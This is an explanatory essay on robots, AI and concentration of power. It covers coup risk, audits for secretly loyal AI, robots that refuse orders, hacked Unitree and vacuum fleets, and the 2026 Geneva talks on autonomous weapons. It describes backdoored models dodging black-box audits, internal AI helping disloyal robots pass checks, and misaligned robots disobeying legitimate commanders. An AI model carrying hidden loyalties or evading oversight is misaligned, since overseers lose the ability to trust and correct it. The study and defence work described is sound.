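A coup might not need humanoid robots, because armed drones and vehicles could block roads and threaten a parliament while people handled the other tasks. But a ruler who wants to govern without human help needs machines that can search houses and guard prisoners, which are the tasks today's robots are least ready for.

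### Musk's "robot army"

The best-known public remark about who should control large numbers of robots came from Elon Musk, in an argument about his pay. He made it on 22 October 2025, on a quarterly earnings call for Tesla, his car company, which is also developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Shareholders were about to vote on a plan that could pay him $1 trillion over ten years and raise his stake in the company from 13% to about 25%. To receive all of it, he would have to meet a series of targets, including delivering a million Optimus robots.

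Musk said his main concern was voting control. If he built "this enormous robot army", he asked, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" The Autopian called this his "most threatening argument" yet for the payday. Futurism called the remarks "extremely peculiar" and quoted his qualification that he wanted "Not control, but a strong influence".

As the call was ending, Musk interrupted his finance chief to return to the subject. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes to have real influence, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* adds that he considered 20% the minimum. He called two firms that advise shareholders "corporate terrorists" because they had recommended voting against his pay plan.

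Musk probably used "army" as a figure of speech for a very large workforce. He was promoting Optimus as a way to end poverty and improve healthcare, and the dispute was about shares, so the remark is not evidence that he planned to use robots against anyone. It does suggest that the head of a company developing humanoids considered control of them important enough to raise with investors, and thought that somebody should be able to remove him.

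Shareholders who can dismiss a chief executive are a check on power, much like soldiers who can refuse to fire. But dismissing a chief executive takes meetings and possibly lawsuits, while a software command could reach a million robots in minutes if the company kept remote control over them. Forethought recommends that a company's AI refuse to help executives undermine the ability of the board or the shareholders to oversee them.

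### Audits and divided command

Forethought wants independent auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties before governments and armies receive them. The auditors would need access to each system's internals, its training data and the code used to train it.

Companies may refuse that much access for reasons of security or commercial secrecy, and auditors without it do badly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a test in which researchers built secretly loyal models in three sizes and tried to catch them with black-box methods, which examine a model's behavior without looking inside it. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model was serving, but it remained low overall. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the samples used to plant the loyalty.

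That result is encouraging if the threat is a foreign spy or a dishonest engineer who slips bad data into an honest company's files, but less so if it is a chief executive, who might decide which data the auditors see. An audit at the time of purchase may also come too late, because if the company's internal AI systems were already disloyal, they could work hard to help the robots pass.

Another safeguard is to divide command so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a veto for judges. These steps would take too long for a country under missile attack, but an exception for emergencies would let a plotter bypass them by declaring one.

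The number of people who must approve an order also matters. If three officials must approve it and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all three approve it 73% of the time. A leader who appoints the officials can raise those odds. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still hurt Nixon politically because they became public.

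Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several companies. Suppose that one company's robots would wrongly obey an order to seize power 10% of the time. If an army buys a third of its robots from each of three such companies, and their faults are independent, all three sets obey only 0.1% of the time, but at least one set obeys about 27% of the time. Buying from three companies therefore protects very well against a coup that needs the whole army, but it nearly triples the chance that a plotter gets at least a third of the robots, which may be enough for some coups. The other two thirds could fight back if somebody still had the authority to order them to.

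A leader determined to seize power might abolish such rules. Forethought argues that removing them would be difficult and visible, and that many people who would grab power if it were easy will not work for years to make it possible. That seems right about opportunists, but some plotters in history have been very patient.

### Robots that refuse orders

The most direct way to restore the missing check is to build it into the machines. Forethought proposes that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, even when a military leader insists his orders are legal.

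If robot soldiers had to obey the law, somebody would have to decide what it required. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the other is acting illegally. If the robots interpret the text strictly, a clever lawyer could find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously, and a plotter could use a powerful AI adviser to search for one. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers have too much power. If they defer to a committee, its members could use them to stage a coup. Forethought rejects each of these solutions in its pure form. Its most confident advice is to test the robots beforehand on an enormous number of strange cases.

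A robot can also be wrong about the facts. It usually has less information about its situation than a soldier does, and a commander could send it false reports that the protesters in front of it are armed invaders. In wartime, an enemy could try to trick an army's robots into treating their lawful orders as criminal.

The deeper objection is that letting a robot refuse orders brings back the AI-driven version of the Terminator scenario, because the robot then judges its commander's orders for itself. A robot with good judgement protects people from a tyrant, but a misaligned one may disobey a legitimate commander at the worst moment, and its disobedience will look normal because it is allowed to refuse. The robot in the off-switch game had the same problem.

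One compromise is to let the robot refuse an attack but never resist being switched off. It could then protect a crowd by refusing to fire, but it would not be allowed to arrest the president or fire on its own side. This removes much of the danger of disobedience, since the robot would be refusing to act rather than rebelling.

It also leaves a gap that a plotter could use. If the robots refused his order to fire, he could switch them all off. He would then need only a small group of loyal soldiers, as in Ghana in 1981, and the robots would have no rule allowing them to stop him.

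## Household and walking robots taken over by intruders

A person or an AI that owns no robots might be able to take over other people's by hacking them, as the AI does with humanoids in the story by Hendrycks and colleagues. Intruders and security researchers have already taken control of real vacuum cleaners and walking robots. A break-in can put thousands of robots with different owners under one party's control, which is the second of the five conditions.

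### Unitree's robot dog

The Go1 is a small four-legged robot that the Chinese company Unitree sold for $2,500 to $8,500. In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed that it came with a remote-access service Unitree had not told buyers about. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal notice of the flaw, the service gave complete control of the robot to Unitree and anyone else with a valid key. An intruder could also use the robot to get into its owner's computer network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that anyone who found the right web address could, without logging in, see where the robots were and watch live video from those online.

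CyberInsider reports a count of 1,919 robots, including some at MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. Police forces and armies also sometimes use robot dogs, so AHA! warns that unexpected remote control could be catastrophic for people nearby. Its notice also mentions making a friend's robot dog do a funny dance. The notice records a demonstration at one of the group's meetings, but no attacks or injuries.

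The researchers had told Unitree in December 2023 that they suspected hidden access. They published their findings more than fifteen months later, and Unitree cancelled the key within two days without announcing it. The company denied that the backdoor was intentional and called it a vulnerability it had since fixed, according to Wikipedia's *Unitree Robotics*. Cancelling the key shut intruders out but left the service on the robots. AHA! advised owners to disable the service, because the problem would return if Unitree issued another key.

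### Robots that can infect one another

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, UniPwn, which affected Unitree's newer Go2 and B2 dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid known to the magazine. An intruder within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically take over others nearby.

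The researchers' published demonstration only made a robot restart. Makris said an intruder could also install software that sent out data and stopped the owner from installing updates, and might end up with "an army of robots". He was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them. IEEE Spectrum reports no real attack and gives no figure for how many robots were exposed.

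Unitree first heard about UniPwn in May and stopped answering the researchers in July. Nine days after the researchers made it public, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme used further flaws in the G1 to take complete control of one from Bluetooth range. An intruder could use the robot to spy on people or switch off the system that stops it bumping into them. It weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could seriously hurt a child. The attack could also spread from robot to robot, but Laflamme tested it on only two, in the same room. This time Unitree fixed the fault on its own servers within about two months of his report and paid him $5,000. He called the collaboration close to ideal. The faults in the robot's own software are harder to fix.

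How far such an infection spreads depends on how many vulnerable robots are close together. If each infected robot infects half a robot on average, a single infection leads to an average of only two infected robots in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each infects two others, the total reaches 2,047 after ten rounds. A G1 alone in a laboratory has no other robot to infect, while dozens in a warehouse might all be infected, though the infection would probably stop at the edge of the site unless somebody moved a robot elsewhere. As robots become more common, they will be closer together, which makes such a flaw more dangerous even if the software gets no worse.

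### Vacuum cleaners

In May 2024, hackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum cleaners in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The Verge's *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024) reports that Ecovacs, a Chinese company, blamed "credential stuffing", which means trying passwords stolen from other services.

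That explanation seems incomplete, because the vacuum of Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, kept shouting obscenities after he changed his password, according to PC Gamer. Researchers had already warned Ecovacs about security flaws. An Australian journalist's team also tested the model with an owner's permission. Fell (2024) reports in *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* that they silently took photographs of him through his vacuum's camera without entering the building. The hijackings frightened people and at least one dog, but these accounts describe no physical injuries.

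In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, accidentally gained access to other people's robot vacuums while trying to steer his own new DJI Romo with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to help, and DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026). SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* puts the number at 6,700 and says he could control them, watch their live video and see floor plans of people's homes.

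Azdoufal reported the problem to DJI and did not attack anyone. DJI said it had already been working on a fix, and later reportedly paid him $30,000. The company released automatic updates on 8 and 10 February, but DroneXL (2026) found that at least one vulnerability was still unfixed a week later.

The largest exposure involves SharkNinja vacuums. A researcher known as tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region of the company's cloud service within 24 hours. About 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands, though that doesn't prove an intruder could control each one. According to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, an intruder might be able to watch the cameras, download maps of homes, collect Wi-Fi passwords and send commands to the vacuums. The intruder would first need physical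 access to one compatible vacuum, which could be their own. The researcher reported the flaw to SharkNinja in March 2026, and the company had still not fixed it when Digital Trends published its article.

### Why one flaw exposes a fleet

Manufacturers save money by giving every robot of a model the same hardware and software and managing them all through the same servers. This also helps intruders, because a method that breaks into one robot may well work on the others.

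| What the robots share | Example | Robots an intruder can reach | How the maker can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key or password | Unitree Go1 | Any that accept the key and are online | Cancel the key |
| A central server | DJI Romo, Shark vacuums | Any the server manages, in any country | Change the server's rules |
| Identical software | The four Unitree models with UniPwn | Any within radio range, then their neighbours | Write an update, which every robot has to install |

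Different products can have the same flaw. All of Unitree's models run software derived from one original codebase, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. That is why UniPwn worked on both robot dogs and humanoids.

A central server also makes repairs faster. DJI could fix the main fault for thousands of vacuums within days, without their owners having to do anything. A robot that never connects to the internet is much harder to attack from another country, but somebody has to install each update by hand, and many owners won't bother.

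Better-known makers do not necessarily have better security. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but Laflamme's later break-in supports the view that even this design was not very good.

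### Criminals, governments and AI

A robot that obeys anyone with the right access will obey a blackmailer, a foreign army or a misaligned AI. These intruders differ mainly in how they might get access and what they would want to do next.

A criminal might use a vacuum's camera to find out when a family is away. A government may not need to break in, because it could pressure a manufacturer in its own country. The Go1's maker could take control of its customers' robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1 sends sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. This doesn't show that any government has used the data or plans to, but owners would have trouble finding out if one did.

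An AI without a body could break into a robot through software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put an AI agent on a G1 and report that it could go from gathering information to preparing an attack, such as one on the manufacturer's servers. Preparing an attack is much easier than carrying one out, but a hijacked robot could be used to take over others. Azdoufal's experience suggests that AI help can lead even a person with no hostile intentions to a serious flaw. Researchers have also found that people can talk some robots controlled by language models into harmful acts.

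To take control of a very large number of robots, an attacker would need access to several makers' products, and a separate flaw for most of them. That favours an AI that can search many products for flaws at once. But defenders can run similar AI on their own products, with the advantage of authorised access to the code.

### Weak motors and short batteries

So far, intruders and researchers have gained access to large fleets of machines that can do almost no physical harm, and to smaller numbers of machines that could injure someone. An attacker who controlled 673,000 robot vacuums could do much more damage by spying on their owners or getting into their home networks than by attacking anyone.

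Walking robots have limits too. Unitree lists its Go1 robot dog at 12 kg, with a load of roughly 3 to 5 kg. It can run at 17 km/h, about as fast as a good runner, so it could knock someone over. But it can climb only steps up to 10 cm high, so the UAL Creative Computing Institute in London tells students not to use it on stairs in its guide, *Using Go1 Edu robot dog by Unitree*. The institute also tells them to keep the robot at least a metre away from people.

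These robots all have to recharge. Owners can hide the charger, lift a small robot off the floor or turn it off, as Swenson did before moving his vacuum to the garage. A 41-kilogram humanoid would be harder to deal with, and its off switch may be within reach of its arms. It would still stop when its battery ran out, unless it could reach a charger or another robot brought it a charged battery.

These limits are good reasons not to expect a massacre by household robots now, but they offer less protection against stronger humanoids or driverless cars. An attacker could also do harm by making robots stop, for example in a hospital that relies on them to deliver medicine.

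### Europol's picture of 2035

Europol, the European Union's police agency, considered some of these possibilities in *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a study from December 2025. It describes a possible Europe in 2035, with robots in homes, hospitals, shops and police stations. Europol presents its scenarios as a way to prepare, and a spokesperson said the agency "can't predict the future".

*Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025) describes a scenario in which criminals hijack care robots that help disabled or elderly people, then use them to spy on families, collect sensitive information, manipulate victims or groom children. Hacked cars and drones could leak data or serve as weapons. A hijacker gains a robot that its victims already trust, whereas the attacker in the SweepBot story had to buy one and get it into the building.

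According to the study, police will probably also have trouble telling whether a robot misbehaved by accident or on purpose. Hijacking makes this harder. If a care robot pushes a patient down the stairs, investigators have to consider faulty software, the owner's orders, the robot's own AI and an intruder, who may have deleted the evidence. Seizing the robot might not end the danger, since at the police station it could still "record, steal, destroy or escape".

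*Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) finds that police have only a limited ability to counter criminals who use unmanned systems on a large scale. It also lists short battery life and dependence on suppliers among the weaknesses of the police's own robots and drones.

Robotics researchers Hart interviewed had doubts. Martim Brandão of King's College London found spying and blackmail through hacked home robots plausible, because there are so many of them and they depend on the internet. He was less confident about terrorist attacks with drones scavenged from war zones, and he worried more about police and intelligence agencies exploiting robots' flaws than about terrorists doing so. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent said that cost and mass production could keep robots from spreading as fast as they do in the study's scenario.

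Brandão's point complicates the remedy, because if police want a secret way into criminals' robots, they have a reason to leave flaws unfixed. Somebody else may then find those flaws.

### Defences and rules

Owners can do a little to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners of Unitree robots should switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. Digital Trends suggests taking a Shark vacuum offline if its owner doesn't use the smart features. Makers can do far more by checking that each account controls only its owner's robots, giving each robot its own key, and answering researchers who report flaws.

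The European Union puts some of this responsibility on makers through two general laws, the Machinery Regulation and, for connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act. In the United States, most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can go on sale. On 28 July 2026 the FCC generally stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The FCC (2026) cites a finding by national security agencies that hostile parties could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to watch Americans. The Pentagon can exempt robots it considers safe.

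The ban covers household robots as well as humanoids and robot dogs. The *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) from Sidley, an American law firm, says that part of the evidence for the ban was a 2026 flaw that exposed video and floor plans from thousands of household robots. This description fits the DJI case.

Country of manufacture is a rough guide to a robot's security. The ban makes it harder for a foreign government to build hidden access into new robots sold in the United States, but an American company can also run a badly designed server. The ban still lets people keep the robots they own and lets shops sell models that the FCC has already approved.

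The ban also does not apply to federal government purchases. A separate proposal, the GUARD Act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from countries the United States considers adversaries. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 July 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

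## Weapons that choose their targets, and the Geneva talks

Hijacked household robots make poor weapons because nobody designed them to hurt anyone. Armies have many machines built to do so, and some can already pick out a target and attack it without a person approving the strike. In November 2026 the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for such machines. After five days and most of a night, they agreed to work on rules for another two years but did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

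### Four jobs in one attack

An attack by an armed machine involves four jobs: steering the machine, recognising possible targets, choosing one, and authorising the strike. Software can do some of these while people do the rest, so the word "autonomous" is often ambiguous. A drone that flies itself home after losing its signal steers autonomously, but it doesn't choose a target.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon doesn't need AI. A landmine, for example, has no software and explodes when someone steps on it.

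| Weapon | Steering | Recognising targets | Choosing one | Authorising the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| "Last-mile" drone | Pilot, then software | Pilot, then software keeps track | Pilot | Pilot, before the final approach |
| Strike from an AI-compiled target list | Depends on the weapon | Software | Software proposes, a person decides | A person |
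| Missile defence in automatic mode | Software | Software | Software | Nobody for each shot, though the crew can switch it off |

Last-mile drones are in use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. AI takes control of them for the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Handing control to AI is useful because a pilot is most likely to lose the radio link in the last few seconds, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers.

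A last-mile drone is not autonomous under the usual definition, because the pilot has chosen the target. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if a child runs into the road. If the software loses the truck it was following and locks on to another, it has chosen a target by mistake.

Ukrainian operators increasingly set a task for a group of machines instead of piloting each one, according to experts cited in РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but people to keep deciding whether to strike. Operators still control Ukraine's ground robots.

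Leaving that decision to a person may give less control than it seems to. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has to judge 120 targets an hour, or one every 30 seconds. A tired operator might approve nearly everything. If the software is right 95% of the time, approving everything would lead to six mistaken strikes an hour, all authorised by a person. The same problem can arise with target lists compiled using AI, like those the Israeli army used in Gaza, even if no weapon fires by itself.

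Fully autonomous weapons have so far had a narrower role. Militaries already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). One reason for using them is speed, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening limits on where and against what they use these weapons, while also developing swarms and bringing AI into targeting.

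### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council described the retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli a year earlier. Their opponents had the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down the retreating fighters and their convoys, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

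Newspapers soon presented this as perhaps the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. The panel's text supports much less. The panel attributed the attacks to drones or autonomous weapons, so ordinary drones might have made them. The text identifies no strike in which a Kargu-2 chose a victim, and even a weapon that can attack without a data link may have had one at the time. STM, the manufacturer, denied the newspapers' version, and its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

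If the panel is right, the drone could do all four jobs once somebody had launched it. STM says that software helps with steering and recognition, but a person authorises the strike. Wreckage would probably not show which account is correct, because the same hardware can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its settings. The drone's internal records or an honest operator's testimony might.

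Either way, a person directed the attack by sending the drone against an enemy in a war. If the drone did choose its own victims, that would set an alarming precedent for the laws of war, but it would provide very little evidence about whether machines might turn on the people who launched them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Armies usually have to buy some of the AI for their weapons from private companies, which can refuse. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, to permit every lawful use of them. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a statement that February that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

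Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces operate. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might let a foreign adversary into American systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

A supplier's refusal, a little like a soldier's refusal to fire, can stop a government from doing something it has the power to order. This check is fragile because the government can look for another supplier. There is also a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should make such decisions. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and no treaty specifically forbids armies from letting a machine choose whom to kill.

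### One objection is enough

Supporters of such a treaty have mostly sought one through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a framework whose specific rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters want a sixth, on autonomous weapons. A campaign paper by Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains that under Article 8, any member or group of members can propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then notifies the other members.

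The members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each of the 128 members independently has a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^128, or about 28%. Even if each has a 99.9% chance, the text fails about one time in eight. Many separate chances to refuse protected the public in the earlier example of a coup that needed 20 commanders, but here they let any government that would rather have no rules block them.

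The example probably exaggerates the number of separate obstacles, since governments watch one another. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet and let another government that is less embarrassed to object do so.

The consensus rule does at least keep the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty on tanks would not achieve much if no country with tanks had accepted it. Critics answer that the members have agreed on very little this way. The convention's last protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The last one to ban a weapon, the protocol on blinding lasers, dates from 1995.

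SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, dates the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons to 2017. Some governments have since tried to build pressure elsewhere. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, the Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026) writes that 70 states supported a joint statement in 2022. Austria and other countries proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, and a 2024 resolution set up informal consultations. Kmentt notes that many countries, particularly in Asia, have never joined the convention, though such weapons could affect them too.

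In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. The proposal had the support of 92% of the states that took part, but in Geneva any opponent that belonged to the convention could block the same proposal alone.

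### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, seven countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press lists the seven countries as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to РБК-Україна, they wanted states to agree on the treaty within a year. A slower proposal, with a 2028 deadline, had clear majority support early in the week.

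The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, and the conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The delegates then spent much of the week in informal sessions behind closed doors.

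The fullest account of what happened to the text is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he makes no secret of his disappointment. But the order of events he gives is specific:

1. By Thursday evening, the draft contained alternatives to its main terms. States might "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them, and the result might be an "instrument" instead of a protocol.
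2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
4. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".
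5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The delegates also had to leave the main hall on Friday so that technicians could prepare the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, and they continued the talks in a smaller room upstairs, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

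Diplomats spent a night on the choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" because the verb affects what governments commit to. Governments that agree to negotiate a treaty accept, at least in principle, that there should be one, but if they agree only to elaborate an instrument, they can take part for two years and then say they only had guidelines in mind. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

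Under the final mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. It could become a binding protocol only if the members agree by consensus, so any government that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can block one in 2028.

The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as telling reporters that the way to a binding agreement "is still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

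Some news reports were more optimistic. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), from Paraguay, says the states agreed to open formal negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, says they failed to agree to do so. The second account seems more accurate, since the delegates removed the word "negotiate" at the last moment.

### Who blocked the treaty

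Reports of the conference disagree about who was responsible. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which summarises Swiss reporting, names the United States "among others". According to a Guardian report summarised by РБК-Україна, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate delay and bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a text that everybody could accept. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations.

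These accounts are partly about different things. Russia seems to have done the most to obstruct the talks that week. It held up the agenda, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes it repeatedly taking the floor on the last day with objections and small amendments. But all three countries opposed binding rules and had voted against negotiations in October.

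American diplomats had already helped weaken the draft report at the expert group's meeting in September, where they and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it, according to РБК-Україна. They removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have been the clearest rule on the fourth job, authorising the strike.

Other governments were more comfortable with the result than their criticism of Russia might suggest. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding political agreement, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. China's position is less clear. It abstained in October, yet РБК-Україна counts it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. A French researcher quoted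 by The Straits Times calls its policy a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as another country was certain to refuse, China could appear willing in Geneva without having to accept a treaty.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. That seems the best summary. Without Russia, the conference might well have agreed to negotiate, but a binding result would still have needed American and Israeli consent, and neither government had shown any sign of giving it.

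### Whether existing law is enough

The governments that oppose a treaty have a better argument than their tactics suggest. Russia holds that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take feasible precautions. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to kill villagers already commits a crime, and a new treaty would only outlaw the same act again.

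A treaty written in 2027 might describe technology that is out of date by 2035. It might also ban a weapon that would kill fewer bystanders than the bomb an army would use instead. And a government that ignores existing rules may ignore new ones too.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that existing law applies, but its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* says that states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons. For example, two governments can both promise to avoid excessive harm to civilians and still disagree about whether a commander must know roughly where a weapon will strike before activating it. The general rule then cannot settle whether either government has broken the law. An ICRC paper from August 2026 says existing law "does not provide all the answers".

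The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and on those designed or used to target people directly. In its working paper for the September meeting, the ICRC also proposes that states allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a tank or a warship. A bridge or a house can also become a lawful target if an army uses it, but recognising this requires knowing what people are doing there, which a camera may not show.

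How often a weapon attacks civilians by mistake depends heavily on its surroundings. Suppose a weapon can tell fighters from civilians correctly 99% of the time, and an army releases enough of these weapons to check everybody in a town with 50 fighters and 10,000 civilians. They would correctly identify about 50 fighters but also mistake 1% of the civilians, or 100 people, for fighters, so two thirds of the people they attacked would be civilians. At sea, with five warships and ten fishing boats in range, the same error rate would lead to a mistaken attack on a fishing boat only about one time in ten.

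A supporter of these weapons could fairly reply that soldiers make mistakes too, and that better software might get the error rate far below 1%. In the town, the weapon would have to mistake fewer than one civilian in 2,000 for a fighter to keep civilians below about a tenth of the people it attacked. It would also have to recognise fighters who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, since the law protects them, and people surrender in many ways that no engineer would think of.

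The Red Cross also has a moral objection, which better software would not remove. Its director for international law, Cordula Droege, says that not every autonomous weapon should be illegal, but that none should target human beings. Leaving the decision to a person probably matters because a person can still feel pity and decide not to kill, although a sceptic may say it makes no difference to a victim who dies either way.

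### Why campaigners call them killer robots

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants much the same treaty as the Red Cross. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others. Despite the coalition's name, its campaigners have usually rejected comparisons with *The Terminator*. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the coalition for years, has told journalists that it is worried about ordinary weapons with growing autonomy, not about walking, talking terminators taking over the world.

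The campaign's case holds even if machines never rebel. In its typical example, a robot following a lawful commander's orders attacks a farmer because its software misidentifies a spade as a rifle. Nobody intended the farmer's death, and it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for it. The commander trusted the software, the programmer never saw the village, and putting the robot on trial would be pointless. In *Slaughterbots*, by contrast, the drones' owners intend the harm.

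The film image also makes the danger seem further off than it is. People who picture a metal skeleton with glowing eyes can look at a cheap drone and conclude that killer robots don't exist yet. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, from the summer of 2026, covered a joint appeal in which the two organisations insisted that autonomous weapons "are not part of a distant future". Opponents of a treaty can also use the film image to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

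The coalition seems to keep its name because "killer robots" attracts attention, even though it then has to explain what the phrase doesn't mean. Few newspapers would put the official term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), in a headline, whereas nearly every report of the Geneva talks had "killer robots" near the top.

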